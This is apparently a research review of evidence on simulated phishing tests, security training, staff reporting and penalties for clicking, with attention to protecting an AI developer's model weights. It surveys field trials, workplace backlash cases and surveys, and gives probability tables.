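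The trials at the logistics company and the hospital deserve the most weight because they compared trained and untrained people for eight months or more. The logistics company trial found that training raised dangerous actions by about one percentage point, and the hospital trial found that it reduced clicks by 1.7 points. Neither workforce was much like an AI developer's, and Lain and his colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to software companies. The financial technology firm is probably a closer match, and training made no significant difference there.

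### AI-written lures and cloned voices

Most anti-phishing training teaches people to spot clues. The first fake email at the Dutch ministry contained seven, including a misspelt sender address, odd capital letters, an altered logo, and the formal Dutch word for "you" where the ministry uses the informal one. An attacker with a language model can easily avoid the mistakes in wording and tone, though the email's strange web address would remain. In *Phake phishing*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that generative AI helps attackers remove spelling mistakes, bad grammar and shoddy formatting.

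Rozema and Davis provide some indirect evidence of how much this matters. People in their trial clicked on the hard emails about twice as often as the easy ones. The hard emails contained fewer clues and fitted the recipient's work more closely. AI makes such emails easier to write because it can remove the clues and adapt the story to each recipient. However, the difficulty rating combines clues and fit, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the extra clicking came from missing clues.

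Teaching people to spot warning signs seemed to help little, even with ordinary phishing emails. At the hospital, training pages that marked the email's warning signs in red worked about as well as general advice. At the university, people who had seen such a page were slightly more likely to click again than people who had seen other pages. If warning signs become rarer, this training will probably help even less.

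None of these trials compared AI-written lures with human-written ones, and none included phone calls, so they can't show whether training protects anyone against a cloned voice. Suppose an engineer with access to the model weights gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like her manager and asks for a login code. Teaching her to listen for something odd probably won't help much if the imitation is good, but she can still hang up and call her manager on the number in the company directory. That works however convincing the voice was, so a company can test whether staff do it and the result will stay meaningful as imitations improve.

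### How much a lower click rate helps

Suppose an attacker sends a message to 100 employees, and each independently has a 4% chance of clicking. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one click is about 98%. If training halves the click rate to 2%, that chance is still about 87%. To bring it below 50%, the company would need a click rate below about 0.7%.

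| People targeted | 10% click rate | 4% click rate | 2% click rate | 1% click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 56% | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 63% |

Each cell shows the chance that at least one person clicks. Lower click rates help much more when there are fewer people to target, such as the 20 whom RAND's benchmark allows to copy the model weights. If an attacker has to fool one of those 20, halving the click rate from 4% to 2% cuts the chance from 56% to 33%, a worthwhile reduction. But the hospital's training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 points. From a starting rate of 10%, that would reduce the chance from 88% to 82%, and the attacker could try again the following month.

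People's choices aren't independent, because a convincing email fools many people and a clumsy one fools almost nobody. If half of an attacker's emails had a click rate of 1% and the other half 7%, the average would still be 4%, but an email sent to 100 people would get at least one click about 82% of the time instead of 98%. The better emails would almost always succeed, though, and the attacker would presumably learn to send more of them.

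A click doesn't necessarily lead to a breach. At the Dutch ministry, only 68% of the people in the control group who clicked then entered a password. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on physical security keys, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, than on more training.

By contrast, a larger number of recipients helps the company when it comes to reporting, because it needs only one report to start responding. If each recipient has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of the first 20 does so is 88%. Among the first 50, it is over 99%. A company can therefore find out about a large attack even if it hasn't persuaded most of its staff to report.

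### What staff reports add

A report rate of 10% is realistic. The logistics company in *Phishing in Organizations* added a report button to its email program, and employees in the trial used it on 9.4% of the fake emails. They kept reporting emails for 15 months without visible fatigue. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

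From these figures, the researchers estimate that an attack on 100 people would produce between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. The five-minute claim is a little optimistic. With a tenth of reports arriving that fast, the chance of at least one within five minutes is about 55% if 8 reports are expected and about 92% if 25 are. Within half an hour, the chance is about 91% even if only 8 are expected.

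Staff also used the button to send in 918 reports of genuine phishing emails in the last five months. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Over the whole trial, staff reported 7,191 emails that weren't part of the tests, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand, which is very little work for a company where 21,000 people had the button.

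Reports often come too late to prevent the first click. Rozema and Davis found that a report came before the first click in only 36% to 55% of the combinations of fake email and training group. In the rest, a fast report could still have limited the damage by letting the security team remove the email from other inboxes, block the website and reset the victim's password.

The results are less reassuring about whether people report their own mistakes. Among the logistics company's employees who fell for a fake email and saw no training page, about 6% reported it immediately, and nearly all of those ticked a box to say that they had followed the link or opened the attachment. This is the closest figure in any of the trials to a self-report rate. It gives little reason to expect a report from the engineer at 6 pm, but it is ambiguous because many of the other 94% may never have noticed their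 mistake.

Telling people that their report was useful may encourage them to report again. Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than employees who didn't get this feedback. But the comparison group included some people who had reported only harmless emails, so part of the difference may come from how good people already were at spotting phishing.

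*Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, by Burda, Allodi and colleagues, examines why people report phishing. It analyses 8,369 emails that staff at a European technical university forwarded to the IT department from February 2019 to March 2021. The university had no report button and ran no official phishing training at the time, yet 1,460 people reported at least one email. Half of them reported only once or twice, and the most active quarter reported at least six emails each.

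The researchers then interviewed 49 people who had each reported at least five emails. Thirty-four mentioned protecting colleagues, 29 helping the university or its IT department, and 24 protecting the university itself. Ten felt a duty to report, eight were annoyed by the emails, and five wanted to fight the hackers. Six reported because they were unsure about an email and wanted somebody to check it. Neither rewards nor fear of punishment was among the 13 motives the researchers identified, which fits with what *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found, that rewards had no benefit.

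The interviewees were unusually keen to report phishing, and people tend to give interviewers flattering reasons, so the study reveals little about why most staff stay silent. It does suggest that many people report to help others, and a security team that embarrasses staff with its tests might lose some of that goodwill.

The interviewees also ranked four phishing emails by how likely they were to report them, and ranked the most convincing one first. But only 9% of the emails in the university's inbox were convincing in both their technical details and their story, according to the researchers' automated rating. This is partly because of what attackers sent, but also because people can't report an email that has fooled them. AI-written phishing emails could therefore reduce reporting as well as increase clicking.

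It is much less clear that phishing tests increase reporting. Training made no significant difference to reporting in Rozema and Davis's trial. In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues analysed, clicking on a test and seeing the training page raised the chance of reporting the next test by only 0.8 percentage points.

McKerchar still thinks the tests are worthwhile if companies treat them as practice in reporting. Sophos has tested its own staff since 2019, and it counts how many people report and how quickly. Staff who click and staff who report get the same follow-up email, apart from the subject line, reminding them how to report. McKerchar gives no figures showing that this works, and Sophos sells email security with a report button. His most convincing argument is that a test lets the security team rehearse its response, from the first report to removing the email from every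 inbox. The rehearsal is useful even if the test doesn't change how other staff behave.

Reports are least dependable against the attack that an AI developer probably has most reason to fear, a carefully written message to a few people with access to the weights. If an attacker writes to five engineers and each has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 41%. AI developers may do better, since frequent computer users at the logistics company had a 22% report rate, which would raise the chance to 71%. But those emails imitated mass phishing, and a message written for five particular engineers would be harder to recognise.

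## When do tests make staff distrust the security team?

A single test can reduce the goodwill towards an employer that leads many people to report phishing. Most of the tests that caused public outrage promised staff money or time off, often soon after the employer had cut jobs, pay or leave.

### Tests that backfired

In September 2020, after a year of buyouts, furloughs and permanent pay cuts, Tribune Publishing, which owned the Chicago Tribune and eight other American newspapers, tested its staff with a fake offer of bonuses. The email, quoted in VICE's *Tribune Publishing Out-Evils Itself With Phishing Email Promising Bonuses*, promised between $5,000 and $10,000 thanks to "the ongoing efforts to cut our costs". Staff who followed the link found a page that began "Oops!" and listed three rules for staying safe online. According to CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*,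 one reporter urged the company to "fire everyone involved". Tribune apologised for the "misleading and insensitive" topic, but said that criminals regularly use such offers and that the company had fallen for similar attacks before.

Nine newsroom unions sent the chief executive a joint letter, which the journalists' union NewsGuild (2020) published online. They wanted the company to apologize fully and to excuse from training the people who had clicked. They also complained that national journalists had reported the first apology before staff heard it.

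Less than three months later, GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, ran a very similar test. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* reproduces an email of 14 December that thanked staff for a record year and offered them $650 in place of the usual holiday party. To claim the money, they had to fill in their details by that Friday. Two days later, the chief security officer told about 500 people that they had "failed our recent phishing test" and had to retake a course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees that year. According to NDTV, it apologised but said that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today".

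In the most recent case, on 16 June 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services, which runs the Canadian province's public health care, sent staff a test email titled "June Holiday". It offered everyone an extra paid day off for their work during the introduction of a new system called CorCare, according to HR Reporter's *'Nothing short of cruel'*. The union CUPE said in *Health care workers deserve respect not scam emails* that staff had missed family time and been unable to take leave because of CorCare. CP24's *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (2026) reports that thousands of people received the email and that union leaders thought it might push some to leave, though ITPro's *'They risk damaging confidence'* puts the number of recipients in the hundreds.

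Ron Johnson, the interim chief executive, apologised to employees, physicians and unions, and promised to review how the organisation develops such exercises. Jerry Earle, who leads another of the unions, told VOCM, a local broadcaster, that he had to contact Johnson to explain what was happening. If that is right, the security team sent an exhausted workforce a message about paid leave without checking with Johnson.

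Staff in these cases were angry about more than the deception. Yvette Coffey, the president of the nurses' union in Newfoundland and Labrador, told VOCM that she objected to the poor judgement behind the email, not to phishing exercises in general. A test can also go wrong without a cruel lure. A consultant told ITPro that a British police force ran a fairly typical test a week after announcing a restructure that would probably include compulsory redundancies. The force's message to people who clicked was "whoops, you've failed this training".

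These cases are a poor guide to how often tests cause resentment. In *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email* (2020), Sjouwerman, the head of KnowBe4, whose platform Tribune used, argues that such failures are rare among more than 10 million simulated tests a month. He has a product to defend, but a handful of scandals is certainly tiny beside that number. But a test becomes a scandal only if somebody makes the email public. Tribune's staff were journalists, and the Canadian staff had several unions. Resentment at a company without journalists or unions could easily go unnoticed, including by its security team.

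### What researchers have measured

The most cited research on this question comes from information systems professors Ryan Wright and Jason Thatcher, who wrote about it for the Harvard Business Review in 2021. Thatcher summarises the article in *Phishing Tests Are Necessary. But They Don't Need to Be Evil*, where he says that "a large-scale field experiment" found evidence that phishing tests can make staff see security teams as agents of harm and feel betrayed by their organisation.

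The idea behind the experiment goes back to *Information Systems Betrayal* (Pienta, Thatcher and colleagues, 2018), which draws on psychological experiments by Koehler and Gershoff. Koehler and Gershoff found that people react unusually strongly when something that should protect them hurts them instead. Some participants would give up an airbag, a vaccine or a smoke alarm over a tiny chance of harm, even though it greatly reduced their risk of dying. Pienta and colleagues expected staff to react the same way when they discover that a security team they thought was there to protect them has been treating them as a weak point. If the company also punishes an employee for clicking on a real phishing email, it is blaming her for a message that its own systems failed to stop.

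One study plan was to survey employees, send them targeted fake phishing emails, tell them what the company had done, and survey them again. But the same people would also be told how the company monitored their emails and keystrokes. Any increase in distrust could therefore have come from the monitoring rather than the phishing test, and the plan mentions no untested group for comparison.

The paper that followed is less of a field experiment than the Harvard Business Review article suggests. For *An Empirical Investigation of The Unintended Consequences of Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), Pienta, Thatcher and colleagues, including Wright, worked with one organisation's security team. They asked people to react to written scenarios, interviewed some of them afterwards, and ran a separate one-off survey of the organisation's employees and an outside panel. They concluded that fake phishing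 and email scanning often make people feel betrayed, and that these people resist security more actively, by avoiding, abandoning or even sabotaging it.

This is reasonable evidence that people can feel betrayed, but weak evidence about what they do next. People imagining a test may overestimate how upset they would be. The one-off survey can't show whether tests made staff resentful or already resentful staff judged the tests more harshly. The abstract gives no effect size for its claim that betrayal happens "often." Wright and Thatcher may have had other data in mind in 2021, but without published figures their field experiment deserves less weight than it usually gets.

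In July 2023, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues recruited 793 people in the UK who used technology at work at least once a week for *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* They asked each participant to imagine reviewing a draft phishing test for their own company. Each participant read one of 16 versions and rated its acceptability from 1 to 10. The versions varied in whether staff had consented beforehand, whether the email promised a pay rise, and whether clicking led to nothing, training, an interview or dismissal. The estimated score was 6.5 for the version with no consent, no pay rise and no consequences.

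| Feature of the test | Change in acceptability |
|---|---|
| Staff consented beforehand | +0.90 |
| The email promised a pay rise | −0.47 |
| Training for people who clicked | +0.29 (not statistically significant) |
| Interview for people who clicked | −1.64 |
| Dismissal for people who clicked | −3.37 |

If these effects are added up, a test with consent and no consequences would score about 7.4. One that offered a false pay rise and led to dismissal without anyone's consent would score about 2.6. Consent offsets only about half of the damage from an interview, so a company can't get permission once and then treat people however it likes.

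The effect of the pay rise is the least certain. It was statistically significant when the researchers analysed each feature separately (p = 0.02), but not in their overall model (p = 0.07), and it could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. Even 0.9 points seems small next to the anger at Tribune. The main reason for the difference is probably that the participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary company that hadn't just cut their pay.

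Respondents also disagreed a lot. The mean score was 5.4, but the most common answers were at the two ends of the scale, and relatively few people chose the middle. A security team that asks staff about its tests and gets a middling average may have one group that doesn't mind the tests and another that strongly objects.

Schwab and colleagues also asked how likely people were to click on the link if they already knew that their employer had sent it. The question was meant to measure protest, and the average answer was only 2.1 out of 10. Neither consent nor the pay rise nor the consequences made a significant difference. When participants explained their answers, 11 mentioned protest and 9 curiosity, but 44 said they would trust the email, so many seem to have misunderstood the question. People may also be reluctant to admit that they would sabotage a test, and it is hard to feel rebellious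 towards a hypothetical employer.

Staff at AI developers may mind tests slightly less than other people, since participants who were more comfortable with technology found them more acceptable. But the correlation was only 0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in scores, so it is too weak to suggest that engineers would accept a test that other people would find insulting.

Verena Distler's 2023 study looked at what happens when people fall for a targeted fake email in their normal surroundings. According to Schwab and colleagues, it found that the unintended consequences included shame and inaction. Inaction is more worrying, because an engineer who types her password into a fake page has to act quickly. But people who did nothing may have realized by then that the email was a test, so the finding doesn't settle how they would react to a real attack.

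Schwab and colleagues cite Brunken and three colleagues (2023), who found that organisations often underestimate the cost of phishing tests because the tests take up so many hours of staff time. Recipients also lose time reading the extra emails and hesitating over genuine ones. If each of 5,000 employees spends one extra minute a month wondering whether an email is a test, the company loses about 83 hours of work a month. That loss is acceptable if the tests help, but the tests are also a small, regular irritation for everyone, including the people who never click.

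### How realistic should a lure be?

Some practitioners think a test has to be as harsh as a real attack. In IT Brew's *Here's how not to do a phishing test*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET says a test should be at least equal to what a criminal might send, "if not slightly better". His colleague Clark Collett told SHRM, a human resources association, that many real phishing emails promise perks and bonuses. Criminals don't avoid the subject of money after layoffs, and may well prefer it then. A company that bans such lures will get lower click rates, but perhaps only because it has left out the emails most likely to succeed.

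Oregon Health & Science University had especially good grounds for calling its test realistic, because it had copied the message from a real scam. The message, sent during the pandemic, offered staff in financial hardship up to $7,500. IT Brew reports that one angry tweet about it got nearly 160,000 likes. The university apologised, saying that the real scam had been exploitative and that the attempt to educate people "felt the same way".

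Murdoch and Sasse make the strongest case against phishing tests in *Still treating users as the enemy*, a 2021 article on Bentham's Gaze, the blog of University College London's information security group. They accuse the firms that sell these tests of entrapment, because the firms try to show that customers need their services by writing messages that almost everyone will click on. They compare the tests to police officers burgling houses to teach people to lock their doors, and think companies should protect staff with security keys and malware filters instead of expecting them to spot every fake. ACM Queue's column *The Kollected Kode Vicious* calls such tests "mean-spirited and abusive".

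The accusation about vendors doesn't fit Tribune very well, since KnowBe4 says that Tribune wrote the email itself. The burglary comparison is also less decisive than it sounds, since companies do pay people to break into their buildings to test security. But a company can repair a weak door. If almost everyone clicks on a promise of money, the company learns only that people like money, and the test annoys its staff.

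Murdoch and Sasse also argue that people who feel tricked want to hit back, so cruel tests increase the risk of insider attacks. This would matter at an AI developer, where one resentful employee with access to model weights could do enormous damage. But Murdoch and Sasse give no example of a phishing test that led to an insider attack, and the low protest scores in the experiment by Schwab and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Both sides have commercial interests. Sasse is chief scientific adviser to OutThink, a security company, and Anscombe and Collett work for another security company.

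Realistic tests have another problem, because the sender matters as much as the message. An employee who learns that a promised bonus was a criminal's trick can be angry at the criminal and ask the security team for help. If the security team made the promise, the employee has nobody obvious to turn to.

Tests are also often less realistic than their defenders suggest. Daniel Pienta told IT Brew that testers give themselves an unfair advantage by letting suspicious attachments through the filters, or by sending a test from a trusted account that a criminal would find very hard to take over. GoDaddy's email about the bonus appeared to come from the company's own domain, so checking the sender's address would have reassured employees. Anscombe agrees with the critics on this point. He told SHRM that a test should contain clues an employee could spot, such as an odd web address, and avoid tricks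 a criminal could never manage.

Most of the dispute goes away if a company separates how hard a message is to spot from how much it hurts to be fooled by it. A convincing request to open a shared document can test whether people check the sender without promising them anything. Lures can succeed without a false gift; the hospital email that fooled 31% of recipients, for example, was about vacation policy. Tests without such gifts give staff no practice with offers of money, but a company can partly make up for this by showing them examples of those scams.

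An AI developer would have to think about which subjects are painful for its own staff. A fake $650 bonus would probably not upset a highly paid engineer much, but a fake message about her visa, the sale of her shares or a round of layoffs might. The attacks the company should worry about most, such as an approach from a fake recruiter or from someone posing as a locked-out colleague, are fairly easy to imitate without touching any of these subjects.

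Wright and Thatcher want companies to keep the tests but to test teams instead of individuals, avoid embarrassing anyone, and reward people for doing well. Wright told SHRM about a company that gave a rubber chicken to people who clicked, and he suggested free coffee for those who report a test and warn their team. He would also reward a team if 80% of its members pass, so that colleagues start asking each other about suspicious emails. Collett replied that real scams usually target individuals, who need to be able to cope alone.

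Team rewards could also discourage people from admitting a click, if one person's click can make her colleagues lose their prize. The security team will see her click in a test, but if she gets used to hiding mistakes, she may also hide one in a real attack, which the team might not detect. Not embarrassing people is the most convincing of the three principles, since it takes almost no money or effort and doesn't depend on rewards, which had no visible benefit in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*.

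Rob Anderson, of the security firm Reliance Cyber, told ITPro that testers should consult personnel, communications and senior managers before they send anything. Any of them would presumably have seen the problem with offering a fake day off in Newfoundland. Simon McNally, of the technology company Thales, told ITPro that lures about pay or leave can also make staff doubt genuine messages on the same subject. The health authority's nurses may now doubt a real offer of a day off.

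A company could also measure how vulnerable its staff are without deceiving anyone. The Bentham's Gaze post *Should you phish your own employees?* (2017) points out that every organisation already receives plenty of genuine phishing emails it could use for this. This avoids the resentment, but the emails arrive at random and vary in difficulty, so results are hard to compare from month to month. They would also reveal little about how staff would respond to a carefully written message sent to five engineers with access to model weights, because a company might rarely receive one and might not recognise it when it did.

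Testing those five engineers may be particularly risky. Pienta told IT Brew that his research had found a "deep and dramatic effect" on workers with privileged access to data who failed a test. Their competence fell after the training, probably because they had lost confidence in their own knowledge. He gave the journalist no figures, and the trials of training don't report results for such people separately. But a developer with only 20 people who can copy the weights should take the finding seriously, and at least talk to those who fail a test instead of sending an automatic email.

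### From disliking a test to withholding a report

Staff can hate a test and still report the next suspicious email. CREST noted that researchers had argued that phishing tests damage trust and reduce reporting in the long run, but that some of these claims had not been directly tested. It added that the claims ignore whether companies use the tests to give feedback, train people or punish them.

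Later research hasn't really closed this gap. Schwab and colleagues come closest to linking dislike with behaviour. They found that people who rated a test as less acceptable were only very slightly more likely to say they would click in protest (a correlation of −0.08), but they didn't ask about reporting. In 2018, Pienta and colleagues listed failing to report phishing attacks as one way employees might resist a security team that had betrayed them, alongside using personal email to get around filters. Their 2024 paper found more avoidance of security, but people who avoid one part of security may still report phishing. None of the employers in the scandals appears to have published report rates from before and after the test.

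The logistics company's employees kept reporting suspicious emails through 15 months of tests, but the test emails weren't designed to exploit a recent pay cut. So ordinary tests probably don't stop people from reporting, but the effect of a cruel one is unknown.

Distrust is likely to suppress admissions of mistakes more than reports of suspicious emails, because even an employee who dislikes the security team may report an email to protect her colleagues. If the engineer at 6 pm last heard from the team when it told her she had failed a test, she may well go home without reporting her mistake and hope that nothing comes of it.

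An engineer who clicks a phishing link might also stay silent without resenting the security team. Volkamer and two colleagues, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, warn that staff may mistake real phishing emails for tests. An engineer who has received a fake email every month could reasonably assume that this was another one and that the security team already knows she clicked. Showing a training page immediately after each test click reduces this problem, because she can learn to treat a missing page as a sign that the attack was real. She loses that sign if the company delays the reveal to measure what share of staff report their own clicks. A company that does this should tell staff to report every click at once, even when they are fairly sure it was a test.

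## Does punishing people who fail make them safer or quieter?

The threat of a penalty for clicking gives employees a reason to be careful with the next email, but also a reason to keep quiet if they click anyway. In CREST's survey of awareness professionals, over 90% of organisations used sanctions. For security breaches, 42% had issued disciplinary warnings, and 15% named and shamed people. Many of the other sanctions were fairly mild: 51% of organisations made people retake an online course, 49% arranged a one-to-one meeting with a security professional, 32% reduced people's access to systems, and 17% locked their computers until they had finished training. Some staff may well see a meeting with a security professional as help. The survey covered more than phishing, so the 42% figure doesn't measure how many organisations discipline people for failing a test. But organisations did respond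 more strongly to people who kept clicking, with further training or sanctions.

It isn't clear why some organisations punish more than others. Blythe, Gray and Collins (2020), in *Human cyber risk management by awareness professionals*, tested whether awareness professionals' use of sanctions depended on factors such as their tendency to blame users or their control over rewards, and found that none made a difference. Perhaps the personnel department decides, or the security team uses whatever the phishing platform offers.

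### Evidence that penalties reduce clicking

Penalties are based on the idea of deterrence, that people break rules less when they expect their employer to catch and punish them. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an online appendix, lists 53 studies of workplace deterrence from 2000 to 2022. In 49 of them, the researchers relied entirely on self-reports, often of whether people intended to follow a policy.

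The results conflict. Several studies found that the likelihood of getting caught influenced people but the severity of the punishment didn't, while others found that severity mattered or that neither did. In one study, people who already disapproved of misusing the internet at work became less willing to follow the rules when they expected harsh sanctions. Only two of the 53 studies looked at side effects, both of monitoring. One found that monitoring made employees less loyal, and the other found that it increased computer abuse. None of the listed findings is about whether people report incidents.

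Kim, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*, sent employees fake phishing emails and found that punishing people who fell for them stopped those people from falling for phishing again. Trained staff also fell for the emails much less often than untrained staff. Senior people were more likely to fall for them, regardless of punishment or training.

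This is the most direct evidence in favour of punishment, but the abstract doesn't report the size of the effect or whether the researchers compared punished clickers with unpunished ones. Without that comparison, a company could easily credit punishment for an improvement that would have happened anyway. In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues analysed, 80% of the people who clicked on one test didn't click on the next, although they had seen nothing harsher than a training page.

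The six-week trial in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* did include such a comparison. The morning after their first mistake, some employees received the warning about mandatory training, with their manager copied, while a control group heard nothing. The percentages below cover only people who made at least one mistake in the three tests.

| Response to a mistake | People | Clicked on two emails | Clicked on all three | Entered a password twice | Entered a password three times |
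|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page immediately | 151 | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training email next morning | 146 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning next morning, copied to manager | 136 | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning clearly worked better than saying nothing. But the control group never learned that they had made a mistake, so some of the difference comes from being told, and the threat may have added very little. People who received the training email, which contained no further threat, entered passwords about as rarely as people who received the warning. However, their supervisors had to make sure they did the training within a week, so both groups knew their boss would hear about the mistake, and that may have deterred them. The numbers are also small. Ten people in the control group entered a password all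 three times, compared with two in the warning group.

Interviews after the trial give some support for penalties. One employee was certain that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. The researchers concluded that some staff had become careless because mistakes in tests had few consequences. An occasional reminder that somebody is paying attention might be enough to correct that.

### What penalties cost

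CREST's project also included a laboratory experiment that imitated what happens to employees who click on a simulated phishing email. Some participants saw a brief training message, some had to take a mandatory course, and some lost part of their payment for the task. All three groups became less susceptible to phishing than a control group.

Participants also thought the course and the lost pay were relatively unfair, and both raised their anxiety and mental workload. The course made them worse at their task as well. The brief message had none of these effects, so CREST recommends it. *4 in 10 firms punish staff for cybersecurity errors* (Horton, 2020), a news article, slightly overstates the harm of punishment. It reports that punishment reduced productivity, but CREST's summary attributes that loss only to the mandatory course.

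CREST's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of any effect, so it's impossible to tell whether the brief message protected people as well as losing money did. An AI developer would need to know this, because it might reasonably accept some extra anxiety if a penalty prevented many more mistakes than the message did among the few people who can copy the model weights, but would have no reason to if the difference was tiny.

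Real penalties probably have greater benefits and do more harm than laboratory experiments suggest. Participants can lose part of their fee, whereas a disciplinary warning can affect an employee's pay, promotion or, if her visa depends on her job, her right to stay in the country. Such warnings would presumably cause more anger too, since Schwab and colleagues found that tests became much less acceptable when clicking led to an interview or dismissal.

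### Does fear stop people reporting?

The security company CybSafe ran the research with CREST's support. John Blythe, then CybSafe's head of behavioural science, told Horton that people who fear punishment are much less likely to report quickly, if at all. That is plausible, and CREST repeats it in its advice to employers, but neither the project's survey nor its experiment tested it.

The most widely circulated figures come from surveys by security companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Employees Fear Punishment for Reporting Security Mistakes* describes a survey that ThinkCyber, a security awareness company, ran at a trade show in 2024. The headline is misleading because the respondents, according to Security on Screen's *Half of employees afraid to report security mistakes*, were cyber professionals. They may know more than most people about how their employers treat mistakes, but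 they aren't typical employees.

According to IT Security Guru (2024), half of the respondents "would not feel free from repercussions" if they reported a mistake. The question was also vague, because "repercussions" could mean dismissal or an awkward conversation, and someone who expects an awkward conversation may still report.

Arctic Wolf, which sells security software, surveyed 1,700 IT leaders and lower-level workers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025). Nearly two-thirds of the senior IT executives said they had clicked on a phishing link, and 17% of those who had clicked said they hadn't reported it. Arctic Wolf guessed that they might have feared punishment or dismissal, but they could also have been embarrassed, busy, or confident that they could deal with the problem themselves.

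If 17% stayed silent, about 83% reported their click, far more than the roughly 6% of employees at the Swiss logistics company who immediately reported falling for a fake email. The gap probably comes more from the methods than from differences between the two groups. A survey can count only clicks that people noticed and remember, and executives may not want to admit that they hid one. Neither ThinkCyber nor Arctic Wolf compared employers that punish mistakes with employers that don't, so their figures can't show that punishment causes silence.

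Guilt can make people want to hide a mistake even if nobody threatens them. *Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat* quotes people who were involved in security incidents at work. One described "this immense feeling of guilt" and wanting the problem to go away, but decided they had to own up. Another, who worked in healthcare funding, recalled a covert test that outside consultants ran for several months. It ended with a presentation "about how terrible we've all been". Deadlines stayed just as tight, so her employer had added shame without removing the pressure that makes people careless.

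### A company that introduced penalties between tests

*A Study on the Change of Capability and Behavior against Phishing Attack* (Yoon, Lee and Lim, 2017) recorded what staff did before and after their employer started punishing mistakes. It followed six quarterly phishing tests in 2015 and 2016 at the IT affiliate of a South Korean telecommunications company. The affiliate had 1,500 employees and 500 workers from partner firms, and each test went to between 400 and 1,000 of them.

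After the second test, the company announced that anyone who clicked the link or opened the attachment would get a warning email and that their head of department would be told. Three failures in a row would lead to formal punishment. Partner workers' results went to the management department at head office. The table shows the results and which lures used a seasonal or topical subject.

| Test | Penalties | Topical lure | Employees who fell for it | Employees who reported it | Partner workers who fell for it | Partner workers who reported it |
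|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | 22.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | No | Yes | 18.5% | 39.0% | 59.5% | 19.0% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 5.2% | 24.2% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1.5% | 50.0% | 4.7% | 20.3% |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 5.2% | 26.5% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| 6 | Yes | No | 0.9% | 37.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

The share of people who fell for the emails dropped immediately after the announcement, from 59.5% to 3.8% among partner workers. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since people did only slightly better on the second test than on the first. Most partner workers (72%) still opened the third email, but few clicked on what was inside.

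The effect on reporting is harder to judge. Employees reported an average of 24.2% of the topical emails before the penalties and 25.3% afterwards, so reporting hardly changed. The average for all the later emails was higher, at 34.4%, but two of them had no topical lure, and staff found those easier to recognise.

Even that comparison depends heavily on the first test, when very few people reported anything. If that test was unusual because staff weren't yet used to being tested, it is fairer to compare the second test, held before the announcement, with the third, held after it. Between those two tests, reporting fell from 39.0% to 24.2% among employees and from 19.0% to 5.7% among partner workers. The figures are therefore compatible with no change in reporting or with a substantial fall.

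Yoon and colleagues put little weight on the report rates because employees often learned about a test from a colleague, and in many departments only the first few people to notice it sent a report. Warnings from colleagues may also explain part of the drop in clicking. The study had no unpunished group for comparison, and Yoon was the company's chief security officer, so he had an interest in the programme's success.

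This IT company, which holds a lot of personal data, resembles an AI developer more than a hospital does, but it had prepared its staff unusually well. Employees had signed security pledges, and the company already had rules for punishing some security violations. Even so, the researchers warn that combining surprise tests with penalties can cause discontent. They recommend running one or two tests before introducing penalties, announcing the change, and escalating from a warning to training to discipline.

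The study also counts every report of a test email, whether or not the person had clicked, and doesn't give the number of people who clicked and then reported their own mistake. No published study appears to have measured how often people reported their own mistakes before and after an employer introduced penalties. The trial in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* could have come close, because the company recorded reports and randomly chose who received the warning. But the researchers compared reporting only for the groups they had promised a reward.

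### Why a fall in reported incidents is ambiguous

Without that evidence, a company has to work out for itself whether its penalties make people careful or quiet. It can't do this from the number of reported incidents alone. If staff report 20 phishing mistakes in the year before the company introduces penalties and 10 in the year after, they may have made fewer mistakes or reported a smaller share of them.

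| | Before penalties | After, if staff are more careful | After, if staff hide more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Mistakes reported | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes hidden | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Self-report rate | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A company can use system logs to tell whether people are making fewer mistakes or just reporting fewer, because the logs record mistakes whether or not anyone admits them. Email logs show who received a malicious message, web traffic shows who opened the page, and login records may show somebody using a stolen password from an unfamiliar device. The company then checks how many of those people told the security team. For phishing tests, the platform already records who clicked and who reported.

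Logs miss some mistakes, but a company can estimate how many by comparing the logs with staff reports, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that the logs show 24 mistakes, staff report 10, and 6 appear in both. The logs recorded 6 of the 10 reported mistakes, or 60%. If they recorded the same share of all mistakes, there were 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40, in total. If they record unreported mistakes less often than reported ones, the true total is higher.

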